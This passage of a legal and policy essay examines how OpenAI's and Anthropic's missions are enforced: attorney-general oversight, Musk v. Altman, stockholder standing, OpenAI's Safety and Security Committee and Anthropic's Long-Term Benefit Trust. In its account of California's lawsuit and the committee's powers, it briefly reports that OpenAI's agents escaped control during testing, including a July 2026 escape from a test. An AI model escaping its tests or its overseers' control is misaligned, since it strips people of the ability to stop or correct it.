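"Presumed" here means that, for eight of the 20 terms, a well-informed group of lawyers found no sign of a breach but could not confirm compliance. The two attorneys general may know much more from their meetings, but neither has published a comparable assessment.

The annual mission report was supposed to fill some of these gaps. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had not published one, and none seems to have appeared by early December, more than a month after the restructuring's first anniversary, so there is no official account of progress. OpenAI could say that "at least annually" sets no exact date, but an attorney general could reasonably answer that a first year without a report does not satisfy the term.

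Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to cover eight topics in the report, including how the committee learned of dangerous incidents and whether selling shares to the public would weaken the nonprofit's control. The memorandum requires none of this detail, but it does require reports that "demonstrate" progress toward the mission. OpenAI might try to meet that requirement with a list of useful products.

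The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. On September 9, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The OpenAI Report Card, an advocacy website that grades OpenAI on the agreement, says it did so "at the last minute", but the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline. The site's stronger criticism is that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

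The site also says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring. Gioino reported that the word disappeared from a tax filing, but the mission in the nonprofit's certificate did not change, so the edit to the filing did not breach the memorandum.

The complaints about conflicts of interest are closer to an attorney general's usual work. According to the Report Card, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. The stakes alone do not show that the terms were unfair. An attorney general could ask who approved the contract, whether those three took part, and what the Foundation did to check, without having to decide what benefits humanity.

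Not For Private Gain is more concerned about how the Foundation sees itself. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's case that the nonprofit is "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization", and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation's grants could be very valuable, since it now has more money than any other American charity, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). But the attorneys general accepted the restructuring partly because the nonprofit would oversee the company's safety decisions, which a foundation that only makes grants would not do.

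### Why California sued under other laws

When the agreements were new, Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI's adherence to its charitable purpose, and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the attack on Hugging Face.

In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, while telling the public that its safeguards were sound. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. Bonta wants court orders to stop the conduct, the surrender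 of any profits from it, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than its charity law, probably because the claims he chose are easier to prove. A charity claim would require him to show that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties, and they could answer that they had made an honest judgment about a vague mission. He can win the unfair competition claim by showing that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were misleading, whatever its mission requires. The first big enforcement action since the restructuring therefore does not so far depend on what "benefit humanity" means, though Bonta reserved his charity powers and could still use them.

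*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta, however, accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If he is right, the promise of "timely information" at regular meetings means little when the company has a strong reason to withhold information.

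Consumer law also lets attorneys general who don't supervise OpenAI's charity, such as Arizona's, protect people in their own states, including teenagers. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI in June 2026 over user safety, data practices and child protection. Eight sued in October over safety, particularly that of young users, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026). Because consumer law also applies to Anthropic and Google, it is more useful than charity law against dangers that all the leading companies create.

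### A standing regulator: the Charity Commission

England and Wales rely less on their attorney general than American states do. The Charity Commission, an independent government department, supervises about 170,000 charities. It collects annual reports and opens inquiries, and in serious cases it can suspend trustees or appoint a manager without first going to court. It deals only with charities, while an American attorney general also handles crime, pollution and consumer fraud.

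Trustees can also ask the Commission for formal advice about their duties. If they follow it in good faith, the law generally treats them as having acted properly, even if the advice proves wrong. This advisory power is closer to interpretive authority than any power Bonta or Jennings has. In the running case, directors who were unsure whether their responsibilities covered job losses could ask the Commission and safely rely on its answer.

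Even so, the Commission, a specialist regulator with a century and a half of experience, has had trouble defining benefit in detail. Charities in England must benefit the public, and the Commission issued guidance on what this required of fee-charging private schools. The schools' association challenged the guidance. In 2011 a tribunal held that a school must offer more than a token benefit to people who cannot afford its fees, but that its trustees decide how much to do beyond this low threshold. The Commission had to withdraw parts of its guidance.

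### Should elected officials interpret the mission?

The best argument for giving attorneys general more say is that the alternatives have worse incentives. OpenAI's directors oversee a business that needs investors' money, and its executives and staff own stock. An attorney general has no stake in the company's profits, can compel evidence, and can lose office for doing the job badly. It seems odd to leave decisions about how much risk to impose on the public entirely to people whom the public cannot remove.

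But the voters who can remove Delaware's attorney general come from a state of about a million residents, while OpenAI's mission refers to all of humanity. People in Kenya can't vote there, and neither can people who are not yet born. In the running case, the choice between releasing and holding the model depended on the interests of those future people.

Local interests have already affected the OpenAI agreements, though far less than they affected Hershey. The first commitment in California's memorandum is to keep both headquarters in the state, and its opening recitals mention jobs and tax revenue. Bonta's statement lists OpenAI's promise to stay "right here in California" among his achievements. The commitment has an innocent explanation, since a company is easier to supervise from nearby. Still, humanity has little interest in which state collects OpenAI's taxes, and an attorney general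 who is proud of keeping a large employer may hesitate to demand something that could drive it away. After a scandal, the incentive can reverse because suing becomes popular.

A more practical problem is that state attorneys general have limited staff and expertise. A 2016 survey by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School counted roughly 350 full-time staff working on charities in state offices nationwide. Delaware's outside advisers on OpenAI's restructuring were lawyers and bankers, who could judge whether 26% was a fair share. Judging whether a model's risk of catastrophe is 0.1% or 0.3% requires different experts, and an office that hired them would still depend on OpenAI for access to the model.

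Attorneys general are better suited to checking the people who interpret the mission than to interpreting it themselves. They can ask whether a director had a financial stake, whether the committee saw the evidence, and whether OpenAI kept its written promises, and a judge can check their answers against documents. The right to hire technical experts at OpenAI's expense, and to be notified when the committee and management disagree about a release, would help California do this more than a general power to decide what benefits humanity.

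## What courts will decide and who may ask them

The California Attorney General supervises well over 100,000 organizations that hold charitable assets and cannot pursue most disputes about their purposes. If nobody else has standing to sue, the directors' interpretation of a mission is final in practice, even if a judge would quickly have rejected it. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation's directors decide that mass unemployment is not a "safety and security" issue. Even if they have misread the phrase, their interpretation will hold unless someone with standing challenges it.

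### Who can sue over a charity's purpose

Section 5142 of the California Corporations Code lists who can sue over a breach of a charitable trust:

- the charitable corporation itself, or a member acting in its name;
- one of its officers or directors;
- anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, or a right to get them back; and
- the attorney general, or a private person whom the attorney general authorizes.

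The list includes directors, whom California's highest court had already allowed to sue in 1964. The researchers in the running case are not on it unless the attorney general authorizes them.

That case concerned the College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons, a California charity that trained osteopaths, doctors whose education puts special emphasis on the muscles and skeleton. In 1961 its board resolved to seek approval as an ordinary medical school and to remove the word "osteopathic" from its name. Three of the 26 trustees sued. The attorney general replied that only he could bring such a case, and he saw no need to because the changes "would not be detrimental to the public interest".

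Traynor (1964) rejected both points in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*. Trustees are few and are responsible for the charity, so letting them sue does not expose it to harassment by the general public. They are also the most likely to find out about a breach. The attorney general had applied the wrong test, because the college had raised money for osteopathy and had to use it for that, even if training ordinary doctors might serve Californians just as well.

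Justice McComb, the only dissenter, thought the legislature had given this job to the attorney general alone, and that nothing in the law let a board minority challenge a vote it had lost.

In *Holt*, Traynor also held that the three trustees could ask a judge to declare what the college's purposes were and whether the majority's plans contradicted them. The majority had pointed out that the college's articles covered all learning about "health maintenance". Traynor replied that, if the three trustees' allegations were true, those words allowed ordinary medicine only so far as it helped to train osteopaths. The right to sue did not restore the college's old purpose. The college joined the University of California in 1965 and is now the medical school at Irvine.

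A board majority might respond to a director's lawsuit by voting that director off the board. *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023) made this less useful by holding that a director who has already sued can continue the case after losing the seat. Under section 5223 of the California Corporations Code, a director can also ask a court to remove colleagues for dishonesty or gross abuse of discretion.

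California wrote these sections for its own corporations, but OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), Delaware's highest court refused to let a director of an ordinary company sue on the company's behalf, largely because stockholders could already do so. A charity has no stockholders, so a dissenting Foundation director would have a decent argument for being allowed to sue, though a court could reject it.

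### The price of a lawsuit at a PBC

At a PBC, the people who are supposed to benefit cannot sue over the balancing duty, and neither can most stockholders. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The $2 million threshold therefore applies to listed companies worth more than $100 million.

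Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each. At that price, the $2 million threshold is about 24,100 shares. Stockholders can pool their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each would just qualify. Their shares must be worth that much on the day they sue. If the price had dropped to $60 by then, their shares would be worth $1,446,000, and they would need another 93 people with 100 shares each.

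While OpenAI Group is unlisted, only the 2% test applies to it. At the company's value in the 2025 restructuring, 2% was worth about $10 billion. Going public would therefore make its directors much easier to sue over the mission, but would also give them more investors to please.

In Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), the threshold applied only to derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf and in which the company receives any money they win. The threshold now covers every action to enforce the balancing duty, so a small stockholder cannot avoid it by suing personally.

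An advocacy group could buy $2 million of Anthropic stock, sue, and sell the stock afterwards. In a derivative suit, the plaintiff must generally have owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision, so the group would have to buy before then. Anthropic's own researchers may be better placed to sue, because those who together hold enough stock would have both the evidence and the standing.

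Suppose that, in the running case, they sued before the release and proved the board had discussed only revenue. A judge could find that the directors had not balanced anything, and could probably order them to wait until they had considered the researchers' evidence. But the directors could then consider it honestly and approve the release again. The judge could not impose a different balance, or award damages to people the model might harm.

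A lawsuit like this could win some time and a better-informed vote, which are worth having only if the researchers are right and the directors can be persuaded.

### Musk v. Altman before the trial

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in California, and later added Microsoft. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. A court could decide whether OpenAI had met those conditions without deciding what benefits humanity.

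According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, OpenAI formed a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. Musk claimed that this and the later deals with Microsoft breached the trust. He also accused OpenAI of fraud and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach its duties.

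Musk first asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI's conversion until the trial. To get one, he had to show that he would probably win. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to her ruling as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Emails discussed the gifts, but no contract or gift document set out terms. Courthouse News reports that she also disagreed with OpenAI's claim that Musk had no evidence of conditions on the gifts.

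Local News Matters quotes the judge as finding "significant and irreparable harm" when the public's money pays for a nonprofit's conversion, and she offered an early trial on that claim. Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, took this as a sign that the conversion was vulnerable to a challenge by someone with clear standing.

In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees submitted a brief supporting Musk. They argued that the nonprofit's control was central to the mission and that OpenAI's leaders had used it to recruit staff. The former employees had no claim of their own, but people who are not parties to a case can offer a court their interpretation in such a brief. The judge does not have to rule on it.

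OpenAI (2025) then asked the judge to decide the trust claim without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust for him to enforce. Much of what he gave had passed through donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds get an immediate tax deduction and give up ownership of the money, but can still recommend which charities receive it. OpenAI said Musk had therefore given up any legal interest in how it used the donations.

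Gonzalez Rogers rejected these arguments in January 2026. She relied partly on a 2005 case in which a court allowed a donor who had funded a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, to sue when the university failed to fill it on the agreed terms. She also thought that many charitable trusts would lose someone who could enforce them if donors lost standing by giving through an intermediary.

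The ruling helps donors who attach conditions to their gifts, though state courts do not have to follow a federal judge's view of California law. It helps donors less if they simply liked a charity's mission statement. A gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, can create a trust, but an outright gift for a charity's general purposes does not. The judge left for trial the question of which kind Musk had made.

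The evidence on OpenAI's intentions was mixed. According to FindLaw's text of the order, Brockman and Altman assured Musk in November 2017 that they were committed to the nonprofit. Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they switched to a for-profit form three months later, "then it was a lie". But Musk himself had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". He also did not reply when Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018.

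### The verdict of May 2026

The trial began on April 28, 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk's donations came without conditions, and that he had sued only after starting a competitor.

Gonzalez Rogers used an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the judge. On May 18, after less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that she accepted the verdict the same day.

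Each claim had its own deadline, and The American Bazaar gives the resulting cut-off dates:

| Claim | Time limit | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | August 5, 2022 |
| Microsoft's help with the breach | 3 years | November 14, 2021 |

The last date is later because Musk did not add Microsoft to the case until November 2024. Musk said he discovered the breach only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment led OpenAI to remove its limits on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that he had known enough by 2019. Musk's public statement in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" did not help his argument.

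OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the outcome "a substantive one". Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) quotes him as saying that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. Time limits do exist partly to stop people from doing that. But a claim can be late and still be correct. The Decoder (2026) published part of the verdict form, on which the jurors had answered only the questions about timing. They and the judge therefore left these questions open:

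- Did Musk's gifts create a charitable trust, and if so, on what conditions?

- Did OpenAI breach it by moving its staff and technology into a for-profit company, or by keeping its models closed?

- Did OpenAI, Altman or Brockman enrich themselves unjustly, and did Microsoft knowingly help with a breach?

- What should a court have ordered if they did?

Nor did anyone rule on whether the 2025 restructuring, or anything else OpenAI has done, fits its mission of benefiting humanity.

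The judge began hearing evidence about remedies while the jury deliberated. Musk's expert, who had attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk announced the verdict.

Undoing the deals with Microsoft would have been difficult even if Musk had won. Under the California Corporations Code, a court cannot cancel a contract for breach of a charitable trust if one of the parties paid in good faith without actually knowing about the restriction. Microsoft could have pointed out that OpenAI repeatedly promised it was not breaching any obligation to anyone. Musk could have pointed to a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" But that question doesn't show that Scott actually knew about a restriction, so Microsoft probably had the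 stronger argument.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported on May 26 that his lawyers were preparing the appeal. By early December, there was no public sign of a ruling. Musk's separate antitrust claims could delay the appeal, because an appeal normally has to wait until the trial judge has decided the whole case or allows part of it to be appealed sooner.

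Fortune (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers expected Musk's appeal to be difficult. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and when Musk should have discovered a breach is largely a question of fact. The advisory jury slightly complicates the appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), says that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, which would have to review the judge's own decision. Even if Musk won the appeal, the likely result would be another trial, not a ruling on the mission.

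The verdict does not prevent an attorney general from raising the same questions, because neither California nor Delaware was a party to the case. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, so a claim about the 2019 transfer could still be in time. Bonta would find it awkward to bring one after agreeing not to oppose the restructuring.

### Should judges decide what benefits humanity?

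There is a reasonable case that courts should not decide what an AI organization's mission requires. The law has no measure of benefit to humanity. In the running case, the right decision depended partly on how much weight to give people who are not yet born. A judge who chose a weight would be relying on personal values, as a director would, but running the company is the director's job.

The people who bring these cases also don't represent humanity well. Musk owned a competing AI company, and the plaintiffs in a PBC case are stockholders. The judge hears the evidence they choose to present, and other people's interests might not come up. The decision could influence later cases for decades, although the technology it concerned might be obsolete within a year.

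Lack of expertise is a weaker objection. Judges decide cases about surgery and chip design with the help of expert witnesses, and they could hear experts on AI risk too. They also often apply vague standards, such as the best interests of a child. But that standard is easier to apply than "benefit humanity", because judges can compare thousands of earlier decisions and each case concerns a particular child.

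If a court refuses to hear any dispute that involves the mission, the board's answer stands, even when the board is corrupt or has not read the papers. Supporters of keeping courts out can overlook this drawback. Directors of a charity with an unreviewable mission would be much like the Bishop of Durham in *Morice*, if he had been free to spend the money on anything.

So the objections justify deference on the large question, but not a refusal to hear the case. Judges can usually decide something narrower:

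| Question | What would count against the directors in the running case |
|---|---|
| Did they follow a proper procedure? | The SSC never received the researchers' evidence |
| Were they loyal? | A director with a stake in the model's revenue voted for release |
| Did they divert assets? | The Foundation gave up valuable rights in the model for nothing |
| Did they plainly contradict the text? | OpenAI Group's minutes give investors' impatience as the reason for ignoring a safety risk |

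A judge can answer the question about procedure from emails and minutes, and the one about loyalty from financial records, without forming an opinion on whether the model is good for the world. Diverted assets may need a valuation, but courts regularly value companies and patents. OpenAI Group's mission-only rule on safety issues also gives a judge a clearer basis for a ruling than the mission clause alone, because the judge could see that investor impatience is not a permitted reason without deciding what the mission requires.

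Courts still have to interpret a charity's purpose when deciding whether it has diverted assets, because the answer depends on how broadly the judge describes that purpose. In *Holt*, the three trustees had a strong case if the purpose was to run an osteopathic college, but hardly any case if it was to teach medicine. A purpose as broad as OpenAI's makes diversion harder to prove, unless the assets are transferred for someone's private gain, which the nonprofit's certificate expressly forbids.

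Directors can pass all four tests and still make a terrible decision. A court would let it stand even if most AI researchers thought it was wrong.

Speed may matter more than any of this. Musk's case took 21 months to go from complaint to a verdict on whether he had filed too late. The researchers could ask for a preliminary injunction instead, but they would need to find someone with standing and show within days or weeks that this person would probably win. They would struggle to show that if the dispute were about the risk estimate itself, because 0.1% and 0.3% are both defensible. Their chances would be better if they could show that management had kept the test results from the committee.

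## Bodies created to guard the mission at OpenAI and Anthropic

A judge may need months to decide whether a claim came too late, and can do little in that time about a model that management wants to release next week. The researchers in the running case would do better with a body inside the organization that can see the test results and act without suing.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each created a mission guardian, a body that does not answer to investors and has power over a for-profit company to protect its mission. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can itself review a particular model and order the company to withhold it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the company's directors and leaves decisions about models to them.

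### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September, the board reconstituted it without him, made Kolter its chair, and set out its powers in a written resolution. The memorandum that the California Attorney General signed a year later preserves those powers. Under paragraph 9, the SSC belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, not to OpenAI Group, and oversees safety and security "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. The Foundation and OpenAI Group must also sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over what OpenAI Group does in that area.

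An approval right delays a model's release while the committee reads the evidence, whereas a committee that could only object would have to act before the launch date. Paragraph 11 lets the SSC halt a model even if it passes the company's own thresholds, and the researchers in the running case would depend on this power. The SSC can also require lesser measures to reduce a risk.

It is less clear how many decisions need approval. The memorandum defines the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring but does not describe that practice. If the committee reviewed only major launches in 2025, the company could argue that a small update or a model for internal use does not need its approval. The contract, which OpenAI had to give to the attorney general but did not have to publish, may settle this.

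Management still makes the first decision about whether to release a model. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the procedure under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then chief executive Sam Altman or someone standing in for him decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A committee that disagrees therefore has to reverse management's decision, which is harder than making the initial decision itself.

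Paragraph 8's mission-only rule for safety and security issues applies to both the SSC's members and OpenAI Group's directors. It excludes stockholders' financial interests and "any other interest". For example, a director could not defend releasing a model by pointing out that the company had promised it to a large hospital chain. The director would have to argue that keeping the promise would benefit humanity.

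The memorandum ties this rule to section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a certificate of incorporation change the board's usual powers and duties. That gives OpenAI an answer to a stockholder who says the rule conflicts with a PBC's duty to balance. The answer may be incomplete because section 141(a) mainly covers who manages a company, while the balancing duty covers what the managers must take into account.

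### What counts as "safety and security"

The approval right and the mission-only rule both apply only to "safety and security", so an argument about what benefits humanity can easily become an argument about what that phrase means. OpenAI has still not publicly defined it, and the memorandum's wording varies. Paragraph 8 covers the broad category of issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", paragraph 9 is about developing and deploying models, and paragraph 10 refers to the safety and security "of AI", which sounds more like a property of the technology than its effects on society.

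Some worries fall within the phrase on any reading, such as a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or a thief copying the model itself. Others are harder:

- **Harm to teenagers.** Paragraph 12 separately commits OpenAI to reducing risks "to teens and others". The company could say that nobody would have written this paragraph if "safety" already covered teenagers. The attorney general could reply that it comes straight after the SSC's powers and also refers to "development and deployment", so it reads like an example.

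- **Concentration of power.** Suppose a model would let a government identify all its critics. Many people would call that unsafe, even if the model worked exactly as its designers intended. But OpenAI's Charter deals with undue concentration of power under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", not under "Long-term safety".

- **Mass unemployment.** The company has the better argument here. In AI, "safety" usually refers to accidents, misuse and loss of control, and a model that replaces a million translators may involve none of these.

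In practice, whoever first classifies the issue may determine whether the SSC rules on it, since an executive who files the researchers' memo under "economic impact" might never send it to the committee. If the committee heard about the issue anyway and claimed the right to rule on it, the company could dispute that right under the contract. A court would then probably treat the committee somewhat as the House of Lords treated university visitors in *Page*. The court would defer to the committee's honest view of what the mission requires on a safety issue, but would decide for itself where the committee's jurisdiction ends.

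OpenAI could avoid much of this by publishing a definition with examples, or by letting the SSC decide doubtful cases. Under the memorandum, the SSC already decides disputes over the Foundation's resources.

### How the committee has worked so far

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is still Kolter's testimony that it had twice formally requested a delay and met no pushback. Even at a company that releases models as often as OpenAI does, an effective committee might request few delays, because managers who know it can stop a release may fix problems before it has to ask. To judge the committee, it would help more to know what the two requests were about than how many there were.

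The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee serve part-time. When the board reorganized the committee in 2024, Zico Kolter ran the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. The other two members were Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. They can ask good questions, but they have to rely on OpenAI's employees to run safety tests and explain the results.

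Paragraph 10 lets the chair, Kolter, attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees and receive whatever information the company's directors receive. He would therefore see a slide deck that management prepared for the board, but not automatically an engineer's warning that went no further than a manager, though he could ask for it if he knew it existed.

The security incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test, exposes a possible gap in the committee's powers. Paragraph 11 mentions halting a release, but OpenAI had not released anything. To stop a test, the SSC would have to rely on its oversight of model development, or argue that a power to require "mitigation measures" includes switching something off. It would have a good argument, but it would have to make it during an emergency.

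Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to disclose much. She thinks the restructuring agreements protect the mission better than OpenAI's earlier plans would have. But she said of the directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

A Delaware board generally chooses the members of its own committees, and nine of the 11 Foundation directors who would choose the SSC's members also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The memorandum bars the SSC's chair from sitting on the company's board, but it does not bar the other members. Nor does it protect Kolter, the chair, from being replaced. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but replacing a member who keeps asking for delays would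 not obviously count as one. There is no public sign that anyone has tried to replace a member for that reason.

Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, is the second director to serve only on the Foundation's board, as paragraph 14 requires. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's LTBT, until 2024. According to Stokel-Walker, Christiano attends OpenAI Group's board as a non-voting observer. He and Kolter can therefore hear the company's views without owing duties to its stockholders.

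The directors who serve only the Foundation still have only two of the 11 votes. They would need six to outvote the rest, so OpenAI would have to replace four of the directors who sit on both boards. Paragraph 14 also sets a number rather than a proportion, so the agreement would allow a board of 20 with only two such directors.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's design depends on who holds which votes, not on a definition of safety. When the trustees choose a director, they can consider anything relevant to the mission, including the candidate's views on unemployment.

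Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors with the right incentives for decisions whose consequences would "reach far beyond Anthropic". After a funding round in 2023, the company created a new class of stock, Class T, for the trust alone. The trust's power grew in stages. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

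The company then reorganized its stock in order to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the sale had closed. The October prospectus from Anthropic sets out five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary stockholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
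| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders hold a majority of the votes on general matters, which include electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Together, the founders and the trust can therefore choose the whole board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that Anthropic warns Class A holders in its prospectus that their votes will usually change nothing.

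Large investors are in a similar position. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, but both hold Class N shares. They can still apply pressure in other ways, because companies that supply Anthropic with chips and computing have rights under contracts covering financing, deliveries and unpaid rent. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to influence Anthropic.

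The founders vote their single Class F share as a group. A majority of the seven directs it, so four people can cast 50.1% of the votes, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. If there is no majority, the share follows the Class A holders' vote. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, may have some extra influence in that case, because two charities have irrevocably given him the right to vote their shares (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026).

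The founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so together they own roughly a tenth of it. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes. The pledge weakens their financial reason to favor a release, but each founder's remaining 48 million shares would still be worth about $4 billion at the offering price of $83.

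A founder can lose a place in the group by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The Class F share ends once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so outsiders could not replace the whole board at once. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and the trust to run it if enough of them leave.

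### The trustees and what they do

The trust has places for five trustees, and four were serving when Anthropic went public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists them:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in the summer of 2026; and
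- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October.

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. None of them has spent a career on AI safety, although the prospectus lists it first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be enough for choosing sensible directors, which does not require knowing how to test a model. The lack of a safety specialist would matter more if a trustee had to decide whether a director had misjudged a 0.3% risk.

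Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, without any say from investors. The company does have some say. Anthropic describes the choice as made "in consultation with" the company, and the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee in advance. KSL reports that the committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. Nasdaq would normally expect independent directors to do this committee's work, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, so an executive can sit on the committee.

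The vacancy also raises a question about independence, because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He may have done nothing wrong as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason not to upset its executives. Requiring a gap of a few years between the two roles would weaken that incentive. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

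According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can advise the company's leaders, and they can elect and remove directors. The certificate in force before the offering also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. That would give the trustees time to talk to their directors or replace them.

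The trustees' majority on Anthropic's board is narrower than it looks. According to Zinner, they need additional approval to fill one of the trust's four seats. Another director elected by the trust, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left the trust with three of the six serving directors, one short of a majority.

There is also no public example of the trust forcing Anthropic to change a decision. Anthropic has restricted access to a model that was unusually good at hacking and has chosen not to build image and video generators, but the prospectus presents these as the company's own choices. The trustees may have encouraged them in private or simply agreed. The SSC's record at OpenAI is thin, but it includes two occasions when the committee asked for something and got it.

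### Who can overrule or end the trust

A trust that chooses a company's directors is only as strong as the rules for changing it, and accounts of those rules have differed.

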